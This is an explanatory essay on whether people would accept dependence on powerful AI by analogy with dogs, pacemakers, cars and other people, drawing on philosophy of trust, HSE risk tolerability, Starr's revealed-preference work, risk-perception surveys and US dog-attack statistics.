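# Whether people would accept dependence on risky machines: comparisons with dogs, pacemakers, cars and other people

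## What does it mean to accept dependence on something risky?

People live with things that sometimes kill them. Dogs maul children, cars crash, pacemakers (implanted devices that keep a heart in rhythm) fail, and other people attack or neglect those who depend on them. Hardly anyone gives up dogs, cars, pacemakers or company because of these dangers. The argument by comparison is that if people accept these dangers for the benefits, they would also accept dependence on powerful AI, even at some risk to life. Powerful AI here means systems capable enough to take over consequential work in places such as hospitals, banks and armies.

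The argument has no canonical text. Reconstructed, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People rely on dogs, pacemakers, cars and other people.
2. Each of these sometimes kills someone.
3. People accept this.
4. Powerful AI resembles these things in the respects that lead people to accept them.
5. So people would accept dependence on powerful AI too.

People rely on dogs, pacemakers, cars and other people, all of which sometimes kill. Whether people accept the deaths depends on what "accept" means. A pedestrian whom nobody ever asked about cars accepts them in one sense but not in another. Most of the dispute is over the claim that these cases are alike. A pacemaker has little in common with a dog, let alone with an AI system, so anyone who makes that claim needs to explain which shared features matter.

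The argument also starts with reliance but ends with dependence, which is stronger. Its conclusion is a prediction about what people would do. It does not follow that they would be wise to do it, or that anyone is entitled to expose them to the risk.

### Reliance, dependence and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, as a driver relies on her brakes even if she has never thought about them. Reliance becomes dependence when a person can't give the thing up without serious loss. A commuter with a good bus route relies on her car, while someone whose job, school and shops are all thirty kilometres away depends on hers. A person who only relies on something can stop using it when she learns of a problem. A person who depends on it may keep using it even if she disapproves, so her continued use is much weaker evidence of approval.

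In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance with the example of a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying, and they can count on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, or on would-be poisoners' fear of the new security guards. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. On her account, to trust people is to rely on their good will, so they can let us down or betray us, not just disappoint us. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed had he slept in one day, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will.

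Baier also explained why dependence is so often dangerous. People can't look after everything they care about alone, so they have to let others close enough to help, and that closeness also lets others do harm. The same is true of software. A system that manages a hospital's drug orders needs access that it could also use to ruin them.

Another standard example, retold by Alberto Giubilini on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, comes from the philosopher Richard Holton, who holds that trusting someone includes a readiness to feel betrayed by them. A climber can get to the top of a rock by taking either a rope or a companion's hand, and the two are equally likely to hold. If the rope gives way, the climber has been unlucky or bought a bad rope, but if the companion offers a hand and then makes no effort to pull, the climber has a grievance. Giubilini adds that the climber can use physics to predict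 whether the rope will hold and, in principle, whether the companion is strong enough, but not whether the companion will be willing to try.

"Betrayal" may be too strong a word for most such failures. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier herself wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", and that later philosophers mostly dropped "let down". A goalkeeper whose defender leaves the near post open feels let down, but betrayal, on this view, belongs to relationships that demand loyalty. The paper also describes a climber who takes the hand of a partner he distrusts because he has nothing else to grab. To a spectator, he looks exactly like a climber who trusts his partner. This is a problem for anyone who infers attitudes from behaviour, as economists do when they use people's choices to work out which risks they will take.

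Incentives widen the gap between reliance and trust. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* notes that reliance responds to practical reasons in a way that trust does not. A climber who is offered enough money may well hang from a stranger's grip, but the money gives her no reason to think better of the stranger. Large benefits from AI could likewise lead people to rely on it heavily without making them trust it.

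Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He was criticising a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust AI systems themselves as well as their makers. On his account, someone who trusts another party has confidence in it, believes it competent, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and expects it to act from good will or a sense of obligation. AI can meet the first three conditions, but Ryan argued that it has no feelings that could give rise to good will and cannot bear responsibility. Some theorists define trust as a prediction of behaviour, whatever the motive. AI easily meets that definition, but Ryan considers this reliance, not trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, and he might disappoint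 them, but he cannot betray them.

Ryan groups dogs with machines. A dog that tears up the couch, a lift that is out of order and a computer that will not start all disappoint their owners, but none of them has betrayed anyone. Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, groups dogs with people instead. For Al, trust serves to signal "I'm counting on you", and a trustworthy person takes that as an extra reason to come through. He thinks dogs can respond in this way, and so can institutions such as hospitals, through the people in them. Cars and recommendation algorithms cannot. YouTube, for example, does not find better videos for viewers who trust it. Al's test therefore puts dogs and people on one side, and cars, current AI and presumably pacemakers on the other.

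Ryan and Al both had fairly modest systems in mind. Ryan considered only narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and Al's examples include YouTube and Google Maps. Al's test is harder to apply to a conversational system that behaves differently when a user tells it how much depends on the answer. One could call this responsiveness to trust or only responsiveness to words, and Al's argument about YouTube doesn't help us choose between them.

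Other philosophers doubt that the line should be drawn between agents and things. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Juri Viehoff (2023) points out that people readily talk of trusting Google Maps, or of not trusting a phone battery to last through a run. He takes seriously C. Thi Nguyen's account, on which to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will come through. On that account, people can trust a rope or the ground they walk on, and Kant's neighbours would have trusted him once they relied on his routine without checking it. Viehoff does not choose between the accounts. He thinks those built around agents are better at making sense of relations between people, while Nguyen's broader account gives better guidance on how deeply to build a technology into one's life. He also sees an overlooked problem with the narrow definition. If machines cannot be trusted by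 definition, it becomes hard to express *distrust* of them, and people may need to do so.

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman measure more than one kind of trust. According to Nathan Wood's account of their work in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), everyday words for trust fall into two groups. Performance trust concerns whether something is reliable and capable, and moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Wood gives the example of a targeting system that would rate highly on performance trust but not at all on moral trust, because it finds and hits enemy vehicles every time but takes no account of civilians nearby. Engineers mostly have performance trust in mind. According to *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025), technical fields usually hold that a system deserves trust if an evaluation shows that it reliably does what its designers built it for.

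Wood defends a version of the dog comparison. He proposes that soldiers and doctors treat opaque AI systems, at least at first, as handlers treat working dogs, with a human clearly answerable for what happens. He grants that the analogy fails in some respects. His proposal is also meant for trained professionals, and it offers no evidence about what the wider public would tolerate.

The distinction between trust and reliance weakens the argument from comparison less than one might expect. If Ryan is right about AI, the comparison with other people loses much of its force, and if Al is right about dogs, so does the comparison with dogs. The comparisons with cars and pacemakers keep their force, since people accept pacemakers without needing good will from them. But a patient with a pacemaker also trusts a surgeon and, indirectly, a manufacturer and the officials who check its work. Ryan and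 Al both say that trust in connection with AI should go to the people who develop and use it. The resemblance would then have to hold for the people and institutions around the machine as well as the machine.

### Accepted, tolerable and acceptable risk

An accepted risk is one that people live with, whether they have weighed it up, have no alternative, or don't know it exists. People exposed to asbestos at work, for example, accepted the risk only in the sense that they went to work. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), 1988, revised 1992) notes that asbestos led to the early deaths of many thousands of them, and that such connections may come to light only long afterwards.

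A risk is acceptable if it is justifiable to run it or to impose it on others. Showing that an accepted risk is also acceptable requires a further argument, usually about consent, beyond the fact that people carry on despite the risk.

HSE's notion of tolerability falls in between. HSE wrote its document after Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, asked for guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. To tolerate a risk, in HSE's sense, is to be willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, confident that someone is properly controlling it. People who tolerate a risk do not regard it as negligible, and they want it kept under review and reduced further where possible. "'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'", HSE wrote, reserving "acceptable" for a risk that people will take pretty well as it is. This use of "acceptable" describes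 an attitude and is weaker than the moral sense of the word.

HSE then set the maximum tolerable chance of death per year at about 1 in 1,000 for any substantial group of workers and 1 in 10,000 for any member of the public at risk from a large industrial plant. At around 1 in a million, it thought further spending on safety would be unreasonable. Between these levels, operators must make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP), and can stop only when the cost of a further precaution is grossly out of proportion to the risk. HSE still uses this approach, and said in June 2025 that it was republishing the framework with no intention of changing the principles.

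HSE based its limit of 1 in 1,000 on the risks that workers in the riskier British industries already put up with. It then made the limit for the public ten times stricter, and noted that the result happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. So a regulator has itself made a small argument from comparison, reasoning from accepted risks to tolerable ones. But HSE attached conditions, and did not treat the traffic figure as permission to run a plant at that level without doing anything more.

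Those conditions are hard to reconcile with the unquestioning reliance that Nguyen describes. A driver who never thinks about her brakes is not reviewing the risk. It remains tolerable in HSE's sense only if someone else, such as a mechanic or a vehicle inspector, still reviews it. For people to tolerate powerful AI in this sense, rather than merely live with it, someone would have to keep reviewing its risks, and people would need reason to believe that this was happening.

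### Whose risk, and per what?

A pacemaker's failure endangers its wearer, but a car can kill a child on the pavement as well as its driver. The risk to the child is bystander risk, which falls on people who neither use the thing nor chose it. HSE observed that people demand very low levels of such involuntary risk compared with what they accept for themselves. It also noted that risk and benefit can easily fall on different people, as when a dam endangers those next to it and serves people living further away. AI is at least partly like a car in this respect because, as Ryan remarks, people who choose not to delegate anything to AI will also be vulnerable to it. The pacemaker is therefore not a fair comparison, since its failure doesn't endanger the patient's neighbours.

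Comparisons of risk also depend on the unit. The table shows the risk of death from three activities per hour, per user and for the country as a whole.

| Activity | Risk of death per hour | Hours per user per year | Risk of death per user per year | Users | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 in 4,000,000 | 400 | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Canoeing | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 1 in 500 | 50,000 | 100 |
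| Solo climbing | 1 in 25,000 | 25 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The hourly rates for canoeing and climbing are HSE's, based on British figures from the early 1960s. The driving rate is calculated from HSE's figure of one death per 200 million kilometres, assuming a speed of 50 kilometres an hour. The hours and numbers of users are only illustrative.

Driving is the worst of the three by deaths per year, canoeing by deaths per user, and climbing by deaths per hour. All three rankings are correct. A transport minister has reason to care about the 2,000 deaths, and someone deciding how to spend a free afternoon has reason to care about the hourly rate. The choice of unit becomes misleading when an advocate picks the one that suits the conclusion. A pacemaker works for all 8,760 hours of the year, so almost any figure per hour will make it look very safe. HSE's rate for driving covers only drivers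 and passengers, not pedestrians, which makes cars look safer than they are.

A yearly risk per person also doesn't show whether people die one at a time or together. In a country of 50 million, a yearly risk of 1 in a million per person, roughly what HSE gave for electrocution at home, could mean 50 separate deaths a year. The same figure could also mean a 1 in a million chance each year that all 50 million die at once. HSE used a separate measure, societal risk, for harm to society as a whole. It suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a major accident, on the scale of the Thames flooding London, was perhaps the most that society would tolerate. HSE added that society might very reasonably demand a lower figure where it has some choice about whether to run the risk.

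## How is the risk people will accept measured?

HSE based its limit for workers on risks they already ran. This was an informal use of revealed preference, which means inferring from people's behaviour how much risk they will take. Researchers can also ask people directly, which gives stated preferences. The two methods give different results even for cars. Most people travel in cars, yet when asked, they tend to say that cars should be several times safer. People may therefore accept the risk of cars in practice while thinking it is too high.

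### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

The best-known attempt to infer acceptance from behaviour is Chauncey Starr's *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969). Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that society uses trial and error to reach acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the accidental deaths it causes. If he was right, old accident statistics record what people have found acceptable.

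To find the pattern in those statistics, Starr divided the deaths from an activity by the hours people spent exposed to it, which gave him fatalities per person-hour. He then put a money value on the benefit. For electricity, he estimated that the American economy would be smaller by about $1,000 per person without it, almost a quarter of national output per head (Otway and Cohen, 1975, *Revealed Preferences*). He sorted the activities into voluntary and involuntary ones, plotted risk against benefit, and looked for a curve through each group.

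He reported that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit:

accepted risk ∝ (benefit)³

Under this rule, people would accept eight times the risk for an activity worth twice as much. Finally, Starr suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of death from disease. Car travel had spread as it became safer, and by the time almost everyone travelled by car, its risk had levelled off slightly below the risk from disease. He thought this level probably reflected society's true judgement.

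Starr's involuntary group consisted of motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards, although driving is a common example of a voluntary risk. There is a good case for including cars, because a commuter who depends on her car didn't choose the risk in the way a skier does. But the same activity can then be voluntary for one person and involuntary for her neighbour, and the analyst's choice of label changes the level of risk counted as acceptable by a factor of 1,000.

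Starr derived a safety standard for nuclear power from a revealed preference, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg went through the figures in a 1970 *Washington Post* column. Starr counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, including every death connected with it in any way. People use electricity despite these deaths, so suppose they accept four a year. If an accident at a nuclear station of the same size spread radiation over a million people and gave 10 of them a fatal cancer, the station could have such an accident every two and a half years (10 deaths divided by four a year) and still be no deadlier than a conventional one.

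No owner would accept that, because a station must last at least 30 years to repay the investment. One such accident every 30 years would average a third of a death a year, a twelfth of the level the public supposedly accepts. On these figures, the owner's need to recover the investment sets a stricter safety limit than the public's revealed tolerance for risk.

Lederberg thought this was the wrong way to analyse the risk. He wrote that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and that with 500, the accidents would have to be 125 years apart to meet the same standard. The count also left out injuries to fetuses and genetic mutations. He could pay for safe wiring at home to reduce his risk from ordinary electricity, but he could not pay to avoid a nuclear accident, and was "not sure where I could emigrate". Starr protested that he had only described the balance society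 strikes, and had neither recommended it as a standard nor used it to argue for nuclear power.

### How firm are the numbers?

Part of the evidence for the cube rule came from mining, where accident rates rose with roughly the third power of the hourly wage. Otway and Cohen objected that a wage is mostly not payment for danger, since a miner in a safe mine would still earn something. They put the basic wage in American coal mining at about $2.00 an hour in 1967. When they subtracted it, risk rose roughly in a straight line with the rest of the wage.

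In an invented example, one miner earns $2.80 an hour and another earns $3.20. The second miner's total pay is 14% higher, and 1.14 cubed is about 1.5, so the cube rule predicts that his job is about 50% more dangerous. His danger money, the pay above the $2.00 base, is also 50% higher, at $1.20 compared with 80 cents. Over a narrow range of wages, the same accident figures can therefore fit both a cube rule for total pay and a straight line for danger money. The two rules give very different predictions of the danger in a job that pays twice as much.

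The wider comparison between activities did no better. When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's own data, they found that voluntary risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit and involuntary risk with about the sixth. Doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and 64 for involuntary ones, compared with eight for both under Starr's rule. The fitted curves also cross, so they are not separated by a constant factor of 1,000. Otway and Cohen did not believe the sixth-power result themselves. They had only three points for the involuntary curve, because Starr had assigned natural hazards no benefit and placed them arbitrarily along the benefit axis.

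Electricity was one of those three points, and its position depends heavily on how one values it. Otway and Cohen replaced Starr's estimate with the output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries and got a benefit of about $100 a head instead of $1,000, though they didn't claim their figure was better. Under a cube rule, a tenfold difference in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold difference in accepted risk. An arguable choice about how to value electricity can therefore matter as much as Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk.

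Otway and Cohen also doubted the disease yardstick. While car travel grew about sevenfold, disposable income in constant dollars grew about fourfold. People may have started driving more because they could afford to, in which case the level at which the risk settled is weak evidence of what they would accept.

Only a less exact version of Starr's findings survives. Otway and Cohen agreed that people's acceptance of a risk seems to depend a good deal on whether they can avoid it and have some control over the outcome. They also thought perceived benefits and perceived costs were clearly related in some way. Starr had attached caveats to his figures, but other people had begun to cite them as if they were laws of human behaviour. An advocate of AI would make the same mistake by cubing its expected benefits to calculate how many deaths people would tolerate.

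### Asking people directly

Starr assumed that society had already arrived at acceptable levels of risk. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff and colleagues tested this by surveying 76 people, who were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or members' husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, skiing, handguns, surgery, motor vehicles and nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could.

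Some participants rated the risks and the others rated the benefits. They gave the least risky or least beneficial item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item five times as risky or beneficial got a 50. The risk group had to consider deaths among everyone affected, which for cars included cyclists and pedestrians. The benefit group had to consider jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and ignore the dangers.

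Everyone then judged whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. The researchers defined a risk as acceptable when making the activity safer would not justify restricting or changing it. Participants who thought something was too risky also wrote how many times safer it would have to be.

In 1978, half of the judgments were that an activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that society had already found an acceptable balance between risk and benefit. Participants also saw little connection between how risky the activities were and how much good they did. A connection appeared only when the researchers divided each perceived risk by the factor by which people wanted it reduced. The resulting levels rose with perceived benefit, but not strongly, with a correlation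 of 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. Participants therefore thought that greater benefits justified greater risks, much as Starr supposed, but did not think that existing risks followed this pattern. They also drew a far weaker distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks than his factor of 1,000.

By 2013, people were more content. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, 66.4% of the judgments were that the risk was acceptable, 25.8% that the activity should be safer and 7.7% that it could be riskier. The later participants may have been less demanding than the earlier ones, who were members of a liberal and environmentally minded civic group. But Fox-Glassman and Weber thought it perhaps more likely that many of the activities had become safer. Smoking rates, for example, had nearly halved. If so, regulation and better engineering had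 helped make these risks acceptable, and people hadn't necessarily become more tolerant of risk.

In 2013, people still wanted cars to be much safer. Participants who had rated risks gave motor vehicles a 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable level of 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3. Those who had rated benefits wanted cars to be 4.7 times safer. However, the factor for any single activity, cars included, should not be given much weight, because some of the others are strange. For example, participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer but were content with smoking as it was. The new survey also found no relationship between acceptable risk and benefit, but that calculation used the same odd factors.

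### Dread and the unknown

The number of deaths does not explain how risky people think something is. Cars kill and injure far more people than nuclear power, but the participants in 2013 rated nuclear power as riskier, at 64 compared with 50 for cars. They rated the benefits almost equally, at 58 for nuclear power and 60 for cars.

To find out what else mattered, Fischhoff and his colleagues also asked participants to rate each item on nine seven-point scales, such as how new the risk was and whether it killed people one at a time or many at once. The ratings were strongly correlated, so the researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations, and found two.

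Slovic's later work, including his 1987 review, made these two dimensions standard. One is dread risk, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly spread, and that they fear instinctively. The other is unknown risk, which is high when the harm is new, delayed, hard to observe, and poorly understood by scientists and by the people exposed. A hazard can be high on one and low on the other, as with plane crashes, which are dreaded but well understood.

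Neither survey included dogs or pacemakers. Surgery is the closest item on the list to a pacemaker, since implanting one requires an operation. The table gives the average ratings from 2013.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Motor vehicles | Surgery | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 3.04 | 3.99 | 5.08 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 4.41 | 2.71 | 2.19 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 4.10 | 2.28 | 5.97 |
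| Common to dreaded | 2.56 | 4.58 | 5.28 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 4.68 | 4.65 | 5.71 |
| Immediate to delayed | 2.23 | 2.96 | 4.39 |
| Known to unknown among those exposed | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.59 |
| Known to unknown in science | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.47 |
| New to old | 5.70 | 4.90 | 3.73 |

People rated the risk from cars as old, well understood, not much dreaded and partly within their control. They dreaded surgery almost as much as nuclear power and felt nearly as helpless about it, but surgery kills one patient at a time, and they rated its benefit at 75, among the highest on the list. So people can accept a technology that frightens them if each person risks only her own life for a large benefit to herself. It is uncertain how far this applies to pacemakers, because someone may dread the operation and then hardly think about the device for years.

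Ratings for dogs can only be inferred from the definition. Dogs are familiar, their attacks do immediate harm, and a dog kills one person at a time, so they would probably rate low for unknown risk and for catastrophe. But a parent might still dread a particular dog intensely.

AI was not among the 30 items either, and any rating for it would depend on what people had in mind. A spelling checker is familiar and its mistakes kill nobody, while a system that controls a power grid could harm many people at once, most of whom had no say in its use. If people were asked only about "AI", the average rating would mix the two and might not fit either. Researchers would do better to ask about particular uses, just as the 1978 list had separate items for commercial flights and private flying.

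A technology's position can also change. Between the two surveys, nuclear power fell from a very high score on unknown risk to only tenth of the 30 items, though people still saw it as extremely catastrophic. Fox-Glassman and Weber warned that both samples were too small for a precise comparison, and that they could not say why any item had moved. Still, people may become familiar with a technology and remain frightened of it.

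Familiarity may not reduce perceived risk. In the 2013 data, people rated an activity as riskier the more they dreaded it and the better known its dangers were. Handguns and smoking, for instance, are well understood and were rated among the riskiest. These two factors together accounted for about 60% of the variation in perceived risk, but only 21% in acceptable risk. Dread therefore predicts how dangerous people will call a technology much better than it predicts how much danger they will accept.

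### What behaviour and answers leave out

Otway and Cohen granted that studying behaviour has the obvious advantage of dealing with real decisions rather than artificial laboratory ones. But accident records show how dangerous something was, not how dangerous people believed it was. Workers who breathed in asbestos had not weighed the damage to their lungs against their wages. People also take risks for reasons, such as prestige, that have little to do with safety. Even if they fully understood a risk in the past, their preferences may have changed since, partly because technology has changed how they live.

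A defender of Starr might reply that people eventually learn about a danger through trial and error, complain, and change the rules or their habits. This seems fair for cars, which have had a century of crashes, inquests and redesign. The argument works less well where the harm appears decades later, or where the first serious error is too large to correct. Starr himself noted that authorities or dogma can distort the public's acceptance of involuntary risks.

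Lack of options is a harder problem, because more information doesn't solve it. Starr found that the risk from the Vietnam War, for society as a whole, was similar to the risk of dying from disease, and he treated the war as a risk taken for some expected long-term benefit. But many of the soldiers were conscripts, so if we count their deaths as evidence of what society accepts, we may be measuring the government's preferences more than theirs.

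An economist could suggest studying only people who have a choice, such as workers who can pick between a dangerous job and a safe one, but the evidence from mining gives this approach little support. Otway and Cohen found that larger coal mines generally paid better than smaller ones and had fewer accidents. If miners had been well informed and free to move, it is hard to see why any of them would have accepted less money for more danger. Presumably some had no better job within reach. The more people depend on something, the more their behaviour will likewise reflect a lack of alternatives.

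Surveys avoid this difficulty because even people who can't escape a risk can say it is too high. But a participant can demand cars that are eight times safer without having to pay for them or drive more slowly. Fischhoff and his colleagues did ask people to weigh the drawbacks of restrictions, but nobody had to live with those drawbacks. The researchers also told participants that the task was difficult, "if not impossible".

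They also told participants that it was similar to voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety, and this comparison suggests a reply. A single voter hardly ever gives anything up because of how she votes either, yet votes determine the rules. A survey of this kind may be a poor guide to what people will buy but a better guide to what they will ask of their governments. Someone who drives to work every day can consistently and sincerely support lower speed limits, because she needs the car but wants it to be less likely to kill someone.

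People ranked the 30 items in nearly the same order in 1978 and 2013, with correlations of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks, even though the samples differed, so the answers are not just noise. People agreed much less about how much safer each activity ought to be. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), participants in 1978 reached 0.50 on this question, and the more varied group in 2013 reached only 0.21 to 0.28. Averages hide this disagreement. When a survey finds that "people" want cars to be eight times safer, many of them may want no change, and others may want a much larger improvement.

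## Why do people live with dogs that can kill?

Neither survey of perceived risk asked about dogs, but people's behaviour towards them is easy to observe. Americans keep about 90 million dogs, in 45.5% of households, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Dog bites surge in U.S., with more than 22,000 reported last year*. They have continued to keep dogs even as deaths from dog attacks have risen steeply.

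### How many people do dogs kill?

Dogs killed about 19 Americans a year from 1979 to 2005, according to *Human fatalities resulting from dog attacks in the United States, 1979-2005* (2009). *Number of Deaths Resulting from Being Bitten or Struck by a Dog*, by Xu and Miniño for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports 468 deaths from 2011 to 2021, or about 43 a year. The yearly total ranged from 31 in 2016 to 81 in 2021, and it has kept rising since then.

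| Year | Deaths in the US | Deaths per million dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 31 | 0.3 |
| 2018 | 35 | 0.4 |
| 2019 | 48 | 0.5 |
| 2020 | 62 | 0.7 |
| 2021 | 81 | 0.9 |
| 2022 | 98 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 96 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 127 | 1.4 |

The figures for 2019, 2020 and 2022 are CDC counts reported in The Week's *Dog attacks are on the rise*. The 2023 figure comes from a law firm's page, *How Many People Are Killed by Dogs Each Year?* This is a weak source, but the firm's total of 420 deaths for 2018 to 2023 matches the sum of the yearly figures.

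The figure for 2024 is a calculation. The National Safety Council's *Your odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose* puts an American's lifetime odds of dying in a dog attack at 1 in 33,899. The National Safety Council's *Odds of Dying* explains the method, which is to divide the population by the year's deaths and then divide the result by life expectancy. Working backwards gives the deaths:

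340,110,989 people ÷ (33,899 × 79.0 years) ≈ 127

The last column of the table assumes 90 million dogs throughout. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Dog Bites by the Numbers* (2024) gives 84 to 89 million, which would make the rates slightly higher. If a dog lives for about 12 years, the 2024 rate is one death for every 60,000 dogs over their lifetimes. The average American's chance of being killed by a dog that year was about 1 in 2.7 million, which is below the 1 in a million at which HSE thought further spending on safety would be unreasonable. The lifetime odds of dying in a motor-vehicle crash, 1 in 101, are more than 300 times the lifetime odds of being killed by a dog.

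Bites are far more common than deaths. AVMA's *National Dog Bite Prevention Week (April 12-18)* (2026) gives the usual figure of more than 4.5 million a year, at least half of them to children, but The Week describes that figure as an estimate from 20 years ago. About 800,000 people a year seek medical attention for bites, according to PropertyCasualty360's *6 things dog owners should know about bite liability* (2025). The study of deaths from 1979 to 2005 put hospital admissions at 6,000 to 13,000 a year.

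Nobody has fully explained the rise in deaths. The Week lists possible causes, including a wave of adoptions during the pandemic, lockdowns that kept children and dogs together, and puppies that grew up without meeting other dogs. But deaths had already risen from 35 to 48 in 2019, before the pandemic. Italy had strict lockdowns too, yet *Fatal Dog Attacks in Italy (2009–2025)* found a fairly stable trend, with 54 deaths over 17 years. That is only about three deaths a year, though, so a moderate rise would be hard to detect.

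Many owners have probably never heard that deaths caused by dogs in the United States have risen sixfold since the late twentieth century. In 2025, PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade publication, was still giving a figure of about 16 deaths a year. The risk was probably so small to begin with that it could grow sixfold without most people noticing, so the fact that Americans still keep dogs doesn't show that they considered the increase and accepted it.

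### Whom do they kill?

Small children and old people are the most vulnerable. Children under 10 had some of the highest death rates in the American data for 1979 to 2005, while according to the law firm's page, people over 55 accounted for more deaths than any other age group from 2018 to 2023. In Italy, young children and the elderly each made up a larger share of deaths than of the population.

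American death certificates record that a dog killed someone, but not whose dog it was, so the national figures can't separate victims in the owner's household from strangers. Individual cases include both. The Week describes a six-month-old baby in Tennessee killed by a pet husky, a man in Los Angeles killed by his own pit bulls, and an 83-year-old man in Alabama mauled by two dogs. *Barking dogs do bite* (2025) found that dogs that injured children tended to be pets the child knew. The victims' group DogsBite.org, quoted in The Week, says that many of the children who die are visiting or staying with a grandparent, family friend or babysitter.

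Even a complete count of household deaths would not show how many victims had accepted the risk. The man in Los Angeles chose his dogs, but the baby in Tennessee had no say about the husky. A child at home is a bystander, like a passer-by, but spends much more time near the dog.

Postal workers are bystanders too, though they have some power to protect themselves. The US Postal Service's *Postal Service Names Top Cities and States for Dog Attacks* describes how Fiona Hudson, a letter carrier in San Antonio, broke a bone when a dog jumped a fence and attacked her. The Postal Service can suspend deliveries where a dog is loose and require an owner who doesn't deal with a dangerous dog to rent a post office box, but a grandchild has no similar way to put pressure on the owner.

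### What makes the risk bearable?

People live with dogs partly because thousands of years of breeding have made them tamer on average than wolves. A dog that attacked its keepers was less likely to leave puppies. Some types are still more dangerous than others, because breeders also selected dogs for guarding and fighting. Vaccination also makes dogs safer to live with. Rabies still kills tens of thousands of people a year worldwide, nearly all of them infected by dogs, but the risk is much smaller in countries that have controlled the disease.

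Dogs are also weak compared with many things that people fear. An adult can often fight off a single dog or shut it behind a door, but a baby can do neither and a frail person may fall. This would help explain why so many of the people dogs kill are very young or very old. A dog can also attack in only one place at a time, and its attack doesn't make other dogs more dangerous.

People can often see an attack coming. The AVMA lists growling, a stiff body, turning away and moving out of reach as signs that a dog is uncomfortable, but says they can be subtle and easy to miss. It advises parents never to leave a child alone with a dog, even a familiar and well-trained one, because an adult can step in before things get worse. A toddler who hugs a sleeping dog can't read the signs and depends on an adult to notice them.

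A final reason is that someone is in charge of the dog. The owner can train it, keep it on a lead, muzzle it, give it away or have a vet put it down, and the authorities can order it killed after a serious attack. The National Canine Research Council argues that people can control the preventable factors in fatal attacks. If so, this supports accepting dogs only where someone actually exercises that control.

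### Liability, insurance and bans

The law gives owners a reason to control their dogs. Under the traditional "one bite" rule, an owner is liable if she knew, or should have known, that her dog was dangerous. Despite the name, a history of lunging at visitors can be warning enough. Under strict liability, she generally has to pay even if the dog had never shown any aggression and she had taken reasonable care. If a gentle dog bites a courier for the first time, the one-bite rule may leave him to bear the cost unless he can show that the owner was careless. Under strict liability, the owner pays, though usually not if the courier was trespassing or had provoked the dog. The rule varies by American state.

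Insurance then spreads the cost. American home insurers paid $1.56 billion for dog-related injuries in 2024, PropertyCasualty360 reports, and ConsumerAffairs puts the average claim at $69,272. Divided among 90 million dogs, the total comes to about $17 per dog a year, although this leaves out injuries for which nobody claimed. Insurance makes it more likely that the owner can pay, but it does little for someone who loses a child, and it doesn't give victims any say in whether to run the risk.

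The British government withdrew its tolerance of one type of dog, the XL Bully, after a series of deaths. It added the XL Bully, a large and muscular type of American bully, to the types restricted under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. Since 31 December 2023, people in England and Wales may not breed, sell, give away or abandon one, and must keep it muzzled and on a lead in public. Since 1 February 2024, they have also needed a certificate of exemption to own one, which requires them to have the dog neutered and microchipped and to carry insurance against injuries to others. Most existing owners could keep their dogs, but the government intended the type to die out.

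Britain seems to have acted because deaths from dog bites rose suddenly and people could blame a recognisable type of dog, which the government could ban without affecting most owners. The number of deaths alone can't explain the decision. According to Newswav's *Fatal dog bites soar by more than 200 per cent*, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents reported six deaths from dog bites in 2022 and 20 a year later. Even the higher figure is only about 0.3 per million people. The American rate in 2024 was slightly higher, at nearly 0.4, but the United States has no national ban on any type of dog, only local bans in some cities and counties.

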